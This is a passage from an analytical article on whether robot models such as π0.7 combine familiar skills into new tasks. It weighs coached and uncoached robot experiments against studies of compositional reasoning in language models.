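Coaching can also improve the controller itself, so that it no longer needs a planner. Tao and colleagues used a vision-language model as the coach and kept the runs in which the robot succeeded. They replaced the step-by-step instructions in those runs with the overall task and fine-tuned one of their policies on them. When tested without a coach on 18 long tasks in kitchens not used for coaching, the policy's success rate rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. The same amount of extra data from human demonstrations raised it only to 49.4%.

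The original policy succeeded in only 41.9% of attempts with the vision-language model coaching it, fewer than it managed alone. With coaching, it succeeded in 28.7% of the attempts it would otherwise have failed, but judging from these figures, it also failed about 43% of the attempts it had completed alone. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since the policy doesn't behave identically every time. Even so, a coach that interrupts at the wrong moment can evidently cause more failures than it prevents.

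The fine-tuned policy had learned to take the next step by itself in new kitchens, but on the same 18 tasks, so learning 18 scripts could explain that result too.

### How to tell a plan from a script

A better test would change the appliance or the order of the steps without any new coaching. The high-level policy from the air fryer experiment could face situations like these:

| Situation | A memorised script | A suitable new plan |
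|---|---|---|
| The air fryer is already open | Grasp the handle and open it | Start by picking up the potato |
| The basket contains a potato that the robot has to replace | Put the second potato in with the first | Take the first potato out |
| The appliance is a steamer with a lift-off lid | Pull on a handle that isn't there | Lift the lid, insert the potato and replace the lid |

The researchers would have to fix the wording of the task in advance, since half an hour of adjusting it could reintroduce the coaching. They should also run each situation with a human coach. If the robot succeeds with the coach but not with the high-level policy, the planning is at fault. If it fails with both, the problem may be the movements, and the test provides little evidence about planning.

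A simpler comparison would use the original kitchen and have a person step through a fixed list of the five commands, pressing a button whenever the robot finished one. If this worked as well as the high-level policy, the policy would have demonstrated only that it can tell when to give the next command.

Physical Intelligence could also replace the human coach with a general-purpose vision-language model that has no coaching data for the task. This approach showed some promise in simulated kitchens. When the policies stalled, a model given only the camera images provided 91% of the benefit of always naming the correct step. But it chose from a short list of steps written for each task, which revealed much of the plan. With an air fryer, it would have to come up with the steps itself.

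Levine said in the interview that if software can write the instructions used for training, it can probably also write them while the robot is working. He considers it an open question whether robots need more of these labels or a better underlying model. Physical Intelligence suggests that future systems could "think through" ways of doing an unfamiliar task before starting, but The Decoder points out that π0.7 does not yet do this on its own.

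## Other tests of recombination in robots

Physical Intelligence itself ran several other tests of π0.7 without coaching the robot through the task. It gave the model short new tasks, commands that contradicted its usual behavior, and a shirt to fold with unfamiliar robot arms. Other research groups have run stricter tests on older models, using small sets of demonstrations that they chose themselves, so they knew which combinations were missing from the training data.

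### Short tasks without a coach

The short new tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping headphones, spinning a desk fan, scooping rice into a rice cooker, spinning a gear set and wiping a ruler. Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 could often do such simple tasks from a single command, but the company published the scores as bars without numbers.

These tests aren't open to the objection that a coach did the combining, but their tasks also have fewer parts to combine. The rice task has three scored steps: picking up the scoop, scooping the rice and pouring it into the cooker. The French press task has only one, pushing the plunger all the way down through the coffee. With only one point available, task progress equals success rate, so the French press bar can't include credit for unfinished runs.

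Some of the short tasks closely resembled ones π0.7 could already do. In another experiment, the model scooped coffee beans into a grinder, and sprayed and wiped the window of a phone booth. The company treated these as tests of memory rather than of new skills, so the training data presumably included recordings of them. Going from beans and a grinder to rice and a cooker is a small step. None of the tasks the company describes so obviously resembles those with the desk fan and the French press, so success with them is better evidence of recombination.

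### Commands that go against a habit

Physical Intelligence designed two reversed tasks to test whether π0.7 follows a command when its training favours the opposite. In the sorting task, the robot had to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes. Seven of the twelve objects were plates, cups, bowls and utensils, and the other five were pieces of rubbish, such as foil and a crisp packet. The robot earned a point for each object it put in the requested container.

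A robot that sorted every item out of habit would score zero, and one that chose containers at random would average six out of twelve. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the robot used the command.

The second test, moving a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, has a less helpful scoring scheme. Four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors, and only two are for taking out the plate and putting it in the fridge. A robot that followed its usual routine could open the fridge, find nothing to take, close it, and then open and close the microwave. It would score 67% without touching the food, under a literal reading of the rules.

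π0.7's advantage over its predecessors is therefore more convincing in the sorting test, where habit alone would have earned nothing.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

For the shirt-folding test on the UR5e arms, the company compared π0.7 with ten of its own teleoperators. They came from the most experienced 2% of its staff and had spent an average of 375 hours operating robots. All were familiar with the lighter arms used for most of the folding data, but they had no practice runs with the UR5e. They had the same starting position, time limit and scoring as the model.

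Each attempt to fold a shirt was scored out of six points. Each of the three folds was worth one point if the edge landed within five inches of where it should be, and the quality of the result was worth up to three. Only a full score counted as a success, so the average score of the failed attempts can be calculated from the overall average and the success rate.

| | Task progress | Success rate | Average score in failed attempts |
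|---|---|---|---|
| Ten operators | 90.9% | 80.6% | About 3.2 out of 6 |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% | About 1.7 out of 6 |

π0.7 succeeded about as often as the operators, but its failures were worse. When people failed, they typically earned about half the points, whereas the model earned little more than a quarter.

The success rates are also less precise than they look. With 24 successes in the operators' 30 attempts, a 95% confidence interval extends from about 63% to 90%, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The reported 80.6% also doesn't match 30 attempts, since 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. The company may have counted the attempts differently than it describes.

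Physical Intelligence chose a demanding comparison in one respect, because these were its best operators. In another respect it was lenient. The company found the UR5e harder to teleoperate than its other robots and less suited to precise grasps, so the operators were at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with their knowledge of folding. With practice, they would probably have improved. The result shows that the model can match skilled people on their first few tries with awkward controls, which would still be useful to a company that wants to record data on cheap, light arms and use it on industrial ones.

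Another transfer test required a bigger change of method. The company had recorded two-armed robots putting shirts into a paper grocery bag, with one arm holding the bag open while the other inserted the shirt. It then tested π0.7 on a single UR5e arm, so there was no second arm to hold the bag open. The model used the arm's longer reach to place the shirts in the bag from above. π0.5 and π0.6 did significantly worse, though they had done well when the robots were more alike, for example when setting a table after training on several kinds of robot.

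The shirt-folding result is at the top of the company's 60% to 80% range for unfamiliar cases. Rates above 90% are common on trained tasks, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap in rates does not isolate the effect of novelty. Some of the new tasks might be difficult even with training, and others might be easy.

### Removing the most varied data

Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth, then tested both on some of the short new tasks. On every task tested, the version without the varied data did significantly worse than both the other version and the full model. This comparison gives better evidence of which part of the training mattered than results from a single finished model, which can't show what produced them.

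The experiment needs the random removal because, if the company had removed only the varied recordings, the drop in performance could have come from having less data. The two reduced versions trained on equal amounts, so the gap between them must come from which recordings were missing, apart from chance differences between training runs. This comparison is the closest that the company's published work on π0.7 comes to causal evidence on new tasks.

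The result could still come from either recombination or near-copies of the test tasks in the varied data. The company could test this by removing only the recordings that resemble the test tasks. It concedes that such a large dataset is very hard to divide cleanly by diversity, and it did not include the air fryer in its experiment.

### Tests with known gaps in the training data

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about what a model has trained on by fine-tuning a released model on a few demonstrations of their own. They still don't know everything in its original training data, but they know exactly which combinations they demonstrated on the test robot.

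*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na et al., 2026) used simulated scenes with cubes and plates in four colours. In the demonstrations, each cube went on the plate of the same colour. The models then had to carry out the other twelve pairings. A harder version, with two cubes, two plates and two buttons, also required pressing a button of a named colour. Its demonstrations covered only the all-red and all-blue sequences.

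The researchers tested π0, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and of a new method called CRAFT.

| Test and model | Demonstrated combinations | New combinations | New combinations with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and plate: π0.5 | 100% | 8.4% | 84.2% |
| Cube and plate: π0 | 100% | 2.8% | 64.3% |
| Cube and plate: GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 72.1% |
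| With a button: π0.5 | 100% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| With a button: π0 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| With a button: GR00T N1.7 | 97.7% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

A robot that handled the cubes perfectly but chose a cube and a plate at random would succeed about 6% of the time. Two of the models did worse than that on the new pairings, although they could clearly pick up and place every cube. This is likely because the cube and plate colours matched in training, so the models needed only half of each instruction.

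This is an unusually harsh training set, so the low scores don't mean that robot models can't recombine anything. The scores also depend on the fine-tuning method. When Yang and colleagues adapted π0.5's vision-language backbone by training only a small set of added parameters, its success on the new cube and plate pairings rose from 8.4% to 46.3%. Training fewer parameters may have preserved more of what the model had already learned. With the same change, π0's score fell to 1.0%.

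CRAFT tries to make the whole instruction matter. For each example, the training procedure works roughly as follows:

1. It takes a moment from a recording, such as the robot carrying the blue cube towards the blue plate.
2. It keeps the picture but changes the instruction to a missing combination, such as the blue cube on the green plate.
3. No recording shows the right movement from that position, so it finds one in which the robot places a different cube on the green plate.
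4. It trains the model so that its internal representation of the required skill, computed from the changed instruction, also produces the correct movement in the second recording.

The method reuses the skill from one recording without copying its joint commands, which would make the robot miss the plate in the new scene. It needs no new demonstrations, but the models do train on the instructions for the missing combinations, so only the movements were new in the test. The researchers also selected the saved version of each model that did best on the test combinations, which somewhat inflates all the scores. This selection can't explain a rise from 8% to 84%, however, because they selected the ordinary models in the same way.

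The results were similar on a real arm, with 20 demonstrations of each matching pair. An ordinary π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at the demonstrated pairings and 9 of 60 at the new ones. With CRAFT, it did equally well on the demonstrated pairings and succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at the new ones. In one example, both versions correctly picked up the blue cube when told to put it on the green plate, but the ordinary version then put it on the blue plate.

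### Falling back on a familiar task

The same group found a smaller but substantial gap in LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. The demonstrations here were less uniform. For instance, the robot had put a bowl on a cabinet, a plate and a stove. Yang and colleagues tested versions of four models that others had fine-tuned on LIBERO, using five new pairings of object and destination. Average success on the six original pick-and-place tasks ranged from 89% to 97%. On the new pairings it was 51% for π0.5, 20% for a variant called π0-FAST, 3% for π0 and 2% for GR00T N1.7.

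In many of the failures, the model competently performed the wrong task. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 put it on the rack, as it had in training. In 38% of its attempts, π0.5 put the right object in a familiar but wrong place. π0 tended to make the opposite mistake, and in 49% of its attempts it completed a trained task that had the right destination but the wrong object. In two trials with no instruction, π0.5 turned on the stove and put the bowl on the plate.

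The success rate also varied widely with the combination tested. π0.5 put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet in 79% of attempts but on the stove in only 22%. Someone who filmed only one of these tasks could have concluded that the model recombines skills well or that it barely does. The air fryer is also a single task, so the company's results on other new tasks matter.

Peng and colleagues independently got a similar figure for π0.5, 46.6%, on their own set of recombined tasks from the same part of LIBERO. They also tested three models from other developers on two sets of new pairings:

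| Model | Trained tasks (two sets) | Recombined tasks (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 96.5% and 95.6% | 11.0% and 32.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% and 97.9% | 0.0% and 1.0% |
| GR00T N1 | 94.1% and 98.3% | 17.9% and 24.1% |

Nearly perfect scores on trained tasks are therefore little evidence of recombination. Models now do so well on the standard LIBERO tasks that their scores hardly differ. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Riemann-1.0* that the model of that name, which predicts both actions and their visual consequences, succeeded at 99.0% of these tasks. On RoboCasa-365, which has long tasks composed of several skills, it scored 62.6%, 8.4 percentage points above the previous best method.

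Peng and colleagues produced their artificial demonstrations with the steering method mentioned earlier. For each of two familiar tasks, they average the numbers inside the model that correspond to the words of the instruction. They then adjust those numbers at every time step. Their formula simplifies to:

```
h_i ← h_i + (1 − 2α)(T1 − T2)
```

Here `h_i` stands for the internal numbers at time step `i`, and `T1` and `T2` are the averages for the two tasks. As `α` rises steadily from 0 to 1, the adjustment first pushes the model towards the first task and away from the second, shrinks to nothing at the halfway point, and then pushes in the opposite direction. If the first task is to put the wine bottle on the rack and the second is to put the bowl on the stove, the robot may pick up the bottle and then carry it to the stove.

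The steering sometimes fails, so the simulator discards any attempt that doesn't complete the new task within a set number of steps. Peng and colleagues kept about 30 to 40 successful runs for each task and used them as demonstrations. For π0, this raised success on the recombined tasks from 2.0% and 16.0% to 85.9% and 90.5%, slightly better than steering the model live. Its scores on the original tasks fell by one to three percentage points.

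This is an efficient way to fill gaps that a developer already knows about, but someone has to choose the missing combinations and a simulator has to check the results. When a robot encounters an unfamiliar appliance in a kitchen, it is unlikely that anyone will have chosen the relevant combinations or set up a simulator in advance.

### When one skill has to follow another

Besides pairing a new object with a new destination, recombination can also involve performing two complete skills in a row, starting the second from wherever the first left the arms and objects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, built a test for this called RoboCombine. Their models had trained on 50 separate simulated tasks but on no sequences. The test consists of 19 two-step sequences, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then putting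 bread in a basket. Each model attempted every sequence 20 times, for 380 attempts under each condition.

The researchers varied how much help the models received. In one condition, a model received the whole command at once. In another, it received the correct single-skill instructions in order, and a separate program estimated when to switch to the next one. In the third, it received the same instructions, but each switch came at exactly the right moment.

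| Model | Single skills | Whole command | Correct steps, estimated timing | Correct steps and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Even with perfect coaching, every model succeeded far less often on sequences than on single skills. FastWAM had the highest success rate on single skills, but Motus was more than three times as successful as FastWAM on the coached sequences. In one sequence, the robot had to place a container on a plate and then turn a switch. When the tasks were separate, Motus completed the first 98% of the time and the second 84% of the time. If neither task had affected the other, it should have completed both in about 82% of attempts, but it never did so under any of the three conditions.

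Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the *handoff*, when the second skill begins. Demonstrations of a single skill usually start with the robot in a standard position, but after another skill, the arm may be somewhere else and objects may have moved. The researchers found that the same second skill could succeed or fail depending on the skill before it.

To fix this, they collected positions from near the end of successful single-skill recordings. They then generated new demonstrations of other single skills that started from those positions, and trained a version of π0.5 on an equal mix of the old and new recordings. The model still never trained on a complete sequence. They compared this with two simpler remedies, and gave all versions the correct steps and timing:

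| Version of π0.5 | Completed the first skill | Completed both | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 133 of 380 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Trained from randomly altered starting positions | 128 of 380 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Arm returned to its standard position between skills | 121 of 380 | 36 | 9.5% |
| Trained from realistic handoff positions | 173 of 380 | 69 | 18.2% |

Returning the arm to its standard position helped, so the arm's position was part of the problem. Training on realistic positions worked about twice as well, so the arm's position can't have been the whole problem. Randomly varying the starting positions helped little.

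The researchers' explanation doesn't fully account for the numbers in the second column, which follow from the published percentages. The original model failed at the first skill in 65% of attempts, before any handoff, so perfect handoffs would have raised its overall success to 35% at most. The combined scenes may have confused the model because they contained objects for both tasks. The new training also helped with the first skill, so part of its benefit did not come from better handoffs.

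These results suggest that joining the steps, which the coach could not do for the robot, was a larger part of π0.7's air fryer task than it seems. The weak results for π0.5 fit the company's finding that coaching did little for its older models. π0.7 may cope better because its training data includes failed and clumsy attempts, which leave arms and objects in many different positions. Zhang and colleagues did not test π0.7, so this is a guess.

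### Training on whole sequences

Zhang and colleagues also tried the alternative of recording people performing complete sequences. They continued training a model on a limited number of these sequences along with the single skills. The model then succeeded in 40.0% of attempts at those sequences, 15.0% at new ones that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% at new ones that did not.

They found the same pattern on a real two-armed robot, using π0.5 and 13 sequences of two to five steps. One sequence was to open a drawer, put a persimmon inside and close the drawer, which is similar to loading an air fryer. The robot made five attempts at each sequence and earned a progress score from 0 to 1. On the four sequences least like the training data, a version trained only on single skills averaged 0.18 when it received the whole command at once. Training on complete sequences reduced this to 0.05.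 When the robot received one instruction at a time and a program decided when to give the next, the average was 0.77.

Each method had only twenty attempts, and the scores include credit for unfinished sequences. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that recordings of whole tasks can teach a model particular routines and make it less flexible. It also supports Physical Intelligence's approach of giving π0.7 one short instruction at a time in the kitchen.

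### Showing a robot the task once

Generalist's GEN-1.5, from August 2026, relies on a different kind of help, a single recorded demonstration in its prompt. Li reports that with this help, and no change to the model's parameters, the robot succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at ten new tasks. The tasks Generalist demonstrated this way include opening a zip, unscrewing a jar lid and pulling a banknote out of a wallet.

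A demonstration contains more information than a spoken command. It shows the order of the steps, roughly where to grip and which way to pull, so the robot doesn't have to work out from other tasks what unscrewing a lid looks like. The 59% therefore measures how well the model can imitate a task after one example, and only indirectly how well it can recombine skills. It isn't comparable with π0.7's 60% to 80%, since the tasks and the help the robots received were both different.

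Two other results come closer to recombination. In one, Generalist's researchers demonstrated two tasks separately, and the robot performed them as one sequence. It added handoff adjustments that neither demonstration contained, such as changing hands and adjusting its grip. In the other, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush was given a banana instead and swept with that. When it was holding a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. But these are individual examples, and the 59% applies to single tasks.

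Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, is cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5. According to Li, Fan warns that learning from one demonstration depends on how far the new task is from the training data. Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of data for the previous version, GEN-1, so it is as hard to tell what was new to the model as it is for π0.7. All the main figures come from Generalist, which has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the model.

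Training GEN-1.5 on about five minutes of demonstrations for each task, with ten small updates to its parameters, still raised its average success rate from 59% to 83%.

Physical Intelligence's customers still fine-tune its models on their own data, through a service the company opened in October 2026. One early partner, Actor, has a wheel loader that scoops up material and tips it into a truck at a commercial site, with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence advertises its latest model as needing less data for fine-tuning, which is more modest than the prospect in the π0.7 paper of users simply asking for a new task.

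## How the result compares with recombination in language models

Physical Intelligence compares π0.7 with a language model that combines its skills in translating into French and writing JSON to give translations in JSON. In the technical paper, it calls this ability to combine knowledge "arguably the cornerstone of generalist capabilities".

Sergey Levine told TechCrunch, in an article that BusinessGhana reposted, how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, surprised researchers with a story about unicorns in the Andes. He wondered where the model had picked up such an odd combination, and he finds it special to see the same thing in robotics.

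Neither example is a very clear case of recombination. Many websites keep their French menus and buttons in JSON files, so a model's web training data probably includes French text in JSON. Writing French and formatting JSON also hardly affect each other. The brackets and quotation marks go around the sentence, and the French inside is the same as it would be in an email. The steps of loading an air fryer depend more on each other. If the left arm pulls the basket only halfway out, the right arm may have no room to insert the potato.

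OpenAI published GPT-2's unicorn story in 2019 with its human-written prompt, which already placed a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the prompt in the style of a news report and added details such as a biologist from La Paz. OpenAI said it took ten tries to get this text, which still described the unicorns as having four horns. The story resembles the coached air fryer runs more than the single-command run, because a person supplied the unusual combination and the model filled in the details.

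### Early tests of language models

Researchers have since tested recombination more systematically. Skill-Mix, from 2023, tests whether a model can write a short text that uses several skills chosen at random from a long list. With three skills, for example, the model might have to write about gardening using a metaphor, a red herring and an appeal to self-interest.

The number of possible requests grows quickly with the number of skills in each request. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs, but about 75 million sets of five. Combining each set of five with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion possible requests. Even a very large collection of web text is unlikely to contain examples of most of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which the test's creators took as a sign that it could combine skills in ways absent from its training data.

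This argument relies on counting, so it works even when nobody can search the training data thoroughly. Physical Intelligence can't search π0.7's training data thoroughly, but it chose its test tasks by hand. If it had drawn them at random from a long list of actions, objects and places, it could have argued that most were probably new without finding every air fryer in its recordings.

Dziri and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. They represented multiplication problems and logic puzzles as graphs of intermediate steps, and found that accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, but almost never succeeded with two four-digit numbers. The researchers suspected that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method.

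Current language models can multiply numbers of any length by writing and running a line of code, so multiplication is no longer a good example of their limits. But they still have difficulty combining many steps without such help.

Also in 2023, Lake and Baroni, who had created the SCAN test, showed that suitable training could largely fix the weakness they had found. They trained a neural network on a long series of exercises, each in a miniature language that gave the made-up words new meanings, so memorising the meanings was useless. The network had to work them out from a few examples and apply them in new combinations. After similar training on SCAN, it handled the "jump" commands almost perfectly, though it still failed on commands that required longer outputs than any in training.

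### Combining facts without writing anything down

A *two-hop question* requires using one fact to look up another. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A language model that can write out its reasoning will usually find Tesla's age first and then the element. Researchers make the model answer immediately to test what it can combine internally.

These tests are a better comparison for π0.7 than ordinary chatbot use, because π0.7 does not write out a plan before it moves. The comparison isn't exact, since a robot can load an air fryer one step at a time. Once the basket is open, the camera images show that the first step is complete, whereas a language model answering a two-hop question has no such record of its progress.

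How well language models combine facts depends heavily on where the facts come from. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on invented facts. They could recall each fact perfectly, but did no better than chance when a question required two of them. Models can do better with real facts, which appear in many contexts in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

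Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. No model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing among the three years, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text.

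π0.7's backbone has 4 billion parameters, so it is closer in size to these models than to the ones behind leading chatbots. Allen-Zhu tested models that had only completed their first stage of training, on 1 trillion tokens, and Gemma3 may do better. Still, the fact that the largest language models can recombine knowledge is weak evidence that a much smaller robot model can.

The training objective may also matter. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a network that answered two-hop questions almost perfectly when they trained it to predict only the answer. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers usually do with language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts needed to answer each question.

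Larger models have quickly become better at combining facts internally. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle with this. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Three years later, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a broader set of questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

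Gemini 3 Pro's scores were higher because the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contained no useful information but gave the network more opportunities to compute. Without them, it scored only 46% and 18%.

GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can combine more steps. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, one set of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person after whom a city's airport is named. The question can name the city directly or describe it in a more roundabout way:

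| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The models made 20 or 50 attempts at each question, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the description became longer, even though each added fact is fairly well known. Errors can accumulate over several steps in language models much as they do in robots.

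The author suspects that part of GPT-6 Astra's improvement comes from a design that passes information through the same layers more than once, which would give the network more chances to look up a fact. π0.7 processes its text and pictures only once for each action chunk, so it may lack this advantage.

### Training models to combine skills

Developers can also train language models to recombine what they know. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with small functions that change a string of letters. If one function reverses a string and another repeats it, applying them in that order turns "abc" into "cba" and then "cbacba".

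In the first stage of the experiment, the researchers taught a model what each function did, with its definition in the prompt. In the second, they removed the definitions, left only meaningless names, and used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if the final string was correct. A blog post also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) gives the example of `func_2(func_16(x), 3)`, where the model has to apply one function to the output of the other without seeing either definition.

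In an earlier account of the work, Yuan and colleagues report that practising single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Once training included problems with two functions, the model learned to solve problems with more, including combinations absent from training. The ability carried over to a number puzzle if the model already had the basic skills for it. Training the model to predict the next token in the same data had none of these effects.

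Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They test this by letting the original model try each problem many times. If it eventually solves as many problems as the trained model, the training may not have added a new ability. According to the blog post, the gap between the two models closed for the simplest string problems but stayed large for problems with three or more functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result in an artificial setting where the researchers knew all the training data. The original model rarely solved the held-out problems, even with far more attempts.

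Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that learning skills separately is often not enough to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of practice on tasks such as editing a list. Models that practised single insertions and deletions improved at those but hardly at mixed sequences. Models that practised whole sequences improved at sequences and usually did about as well as the first group on single operations.

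Training language models on short combinations of problems can help them solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a method that joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%.

How well a model recombines skills also depends on how they are arranged. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model combines numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could use arrangements they had not seen in training. They learned balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

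The studies differ on whether a model needs worked examples before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if the model had first trained on worked examples of two-part chains. Without them, the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve each part. The paper notes a tension with the string experiment, which needed no such examples. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds, and a model without worked examples may occasionally solve a two-part problem but never a five-part one.

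This evidence points to a difference between π0.7 and current language models. π0.7 learned mainly by imitating recorded movements. Some of those recordings came from specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, but these had practised familiar jobs such as folding laundry, not new combinations. He and colleagues found that language models trained on worked solutions did well on problems of familiar size but much worse on larger ones, while models trained with reinforcement learning coped better with the larger problems. The poor results from training on worked solutions resemble those of the robot tests in which a model that imitated whole sequences learned little beyond those sequences.

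Imitation may still be enough if the data is sufficiently varied. GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next token, but as Lee points out, it could translate text and answer trivia questions without separate training for each task. Physical Intelligence is betting on a similar result for robots. The company also suggests that π0.7 could later use reinforcement learning to practise a new task by itself.

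### When software divides up the task

Language models also have an equivalent of the person coaching the robot, called a *harness*. This is the software that determines what text a model receives and what it can do with its answers. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) notes that language models can now solve problems beyond human ability but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

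In the most successful harness the researchers tested, a long document stays outside the main model. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, sends them to other copies of a language model and combines the answers. Each copy receives a short, familiar task, even if the whole task is unlike anything in training. They trained this system on short tasks and found that it could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The main model by itself improved less on the long tasks.

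The coached air fryer runs work on the same principle. π0.7 receives a fairly familiar request, such as "pick up the sweet potato", and never has to plan the whole task. If we credit a language model and its harness jointly for solving a long problem, it seems fair to credit π0.7 and its high-level policy jointly for loading the fryer.

But the two systems differ in how they learned to divide up tasks. The language model worked out how through reinforcement learning, and its method carried over to some new subjects. For example, training on questions about writing style helped it with questions about mathematics. π0.7's high-level policy learned from a person's instructions for a task, and the company then tested it on the same task. To match the language result, it would have to divide up a task that nobody had coached it on.

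### What is harder for a robot

Language models train on far more data than robot models. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, according to Lee. Physical Intelligence's own recordings for π0, four years later, contained 903 million time steps, about 330 times fewer. This ratio understates the difference, because consecutive time steps are often only a fiftieth of a second apart and look almost the same. The company has collected more data since then, but the training data for language models has grown too. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models each trained on 1 trillion tokens, at about $100,000 per run.

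The coverage of the data may matter more than its size. People have written about nearly everything they do, for reasons unrelated to AI, but hardly anyone records a robot arm's joint positions except to train a robot. Web data and videos of people therefore cannot supply these measurements to π0.7.

Text is also easier to combine. In the string experiment, "cba" is the same three letters whichever function produced it, so the next function can use it unchanged. A robot never picks up a potato in exactly the same way twice, so its next movement has to allow for differences in how deep the potato sits in the gripper and at what angle. Friction and contact also vary. A basket that sticks slightly needs a different pull, and the cameras may not show that it is stuck until the gripper has started to slip.

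Language models have a milder form of this problem. He et al. argue that training on single skills may not prepare a model for the intermediate results it produces during a longer task. Robots have the same trouble when one skill leaves the arm in an unfamiliar position for the next. Their problem is harder because an arm, a potato and a basket can be in endlessly many states, while a list of numbers has a limited number.

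A language model can also write out several solutions, check them and discard the bad ones before anyone acts on the result. A robot could plan this way too, and Physical Intelligence hopes that future systems will try out ideas and revise them. But planning cannot fully replace trying the movement. If the potato falls behind the fryer, the robot has to deal with the new situation or wait for someone to put it back.

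This makes practice slow. OpenAI could generate ten versions of the unicorn story quickly, and reinforcement learning relies on many attempts. If a task took a million five-minute attempts to learn, a single robot would need more than nine years, not including the time to reset the kitchen. Simulation is faster, but it would have to reproduce friction and contact well enough for the skill to work on a real robot.

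Testing robots is slow for the same reason. The GPT-6 Astra experiment used 24 questions and collected 540 answers from each of two models. At five minutes per run, 540 robot runs would take 45 hours. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 language models and 43 collections of test questions. Robotics has no comparable set of physical tests, so it is hard to tell whether π0.7 recombines skills widely or only in the cases the company tried.

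### Tracing an ability to its source

Language researchers also have better tools for identifying which training data contributed to an answer. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. They applied the method to language models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using about 5 million documents from the models' training data.

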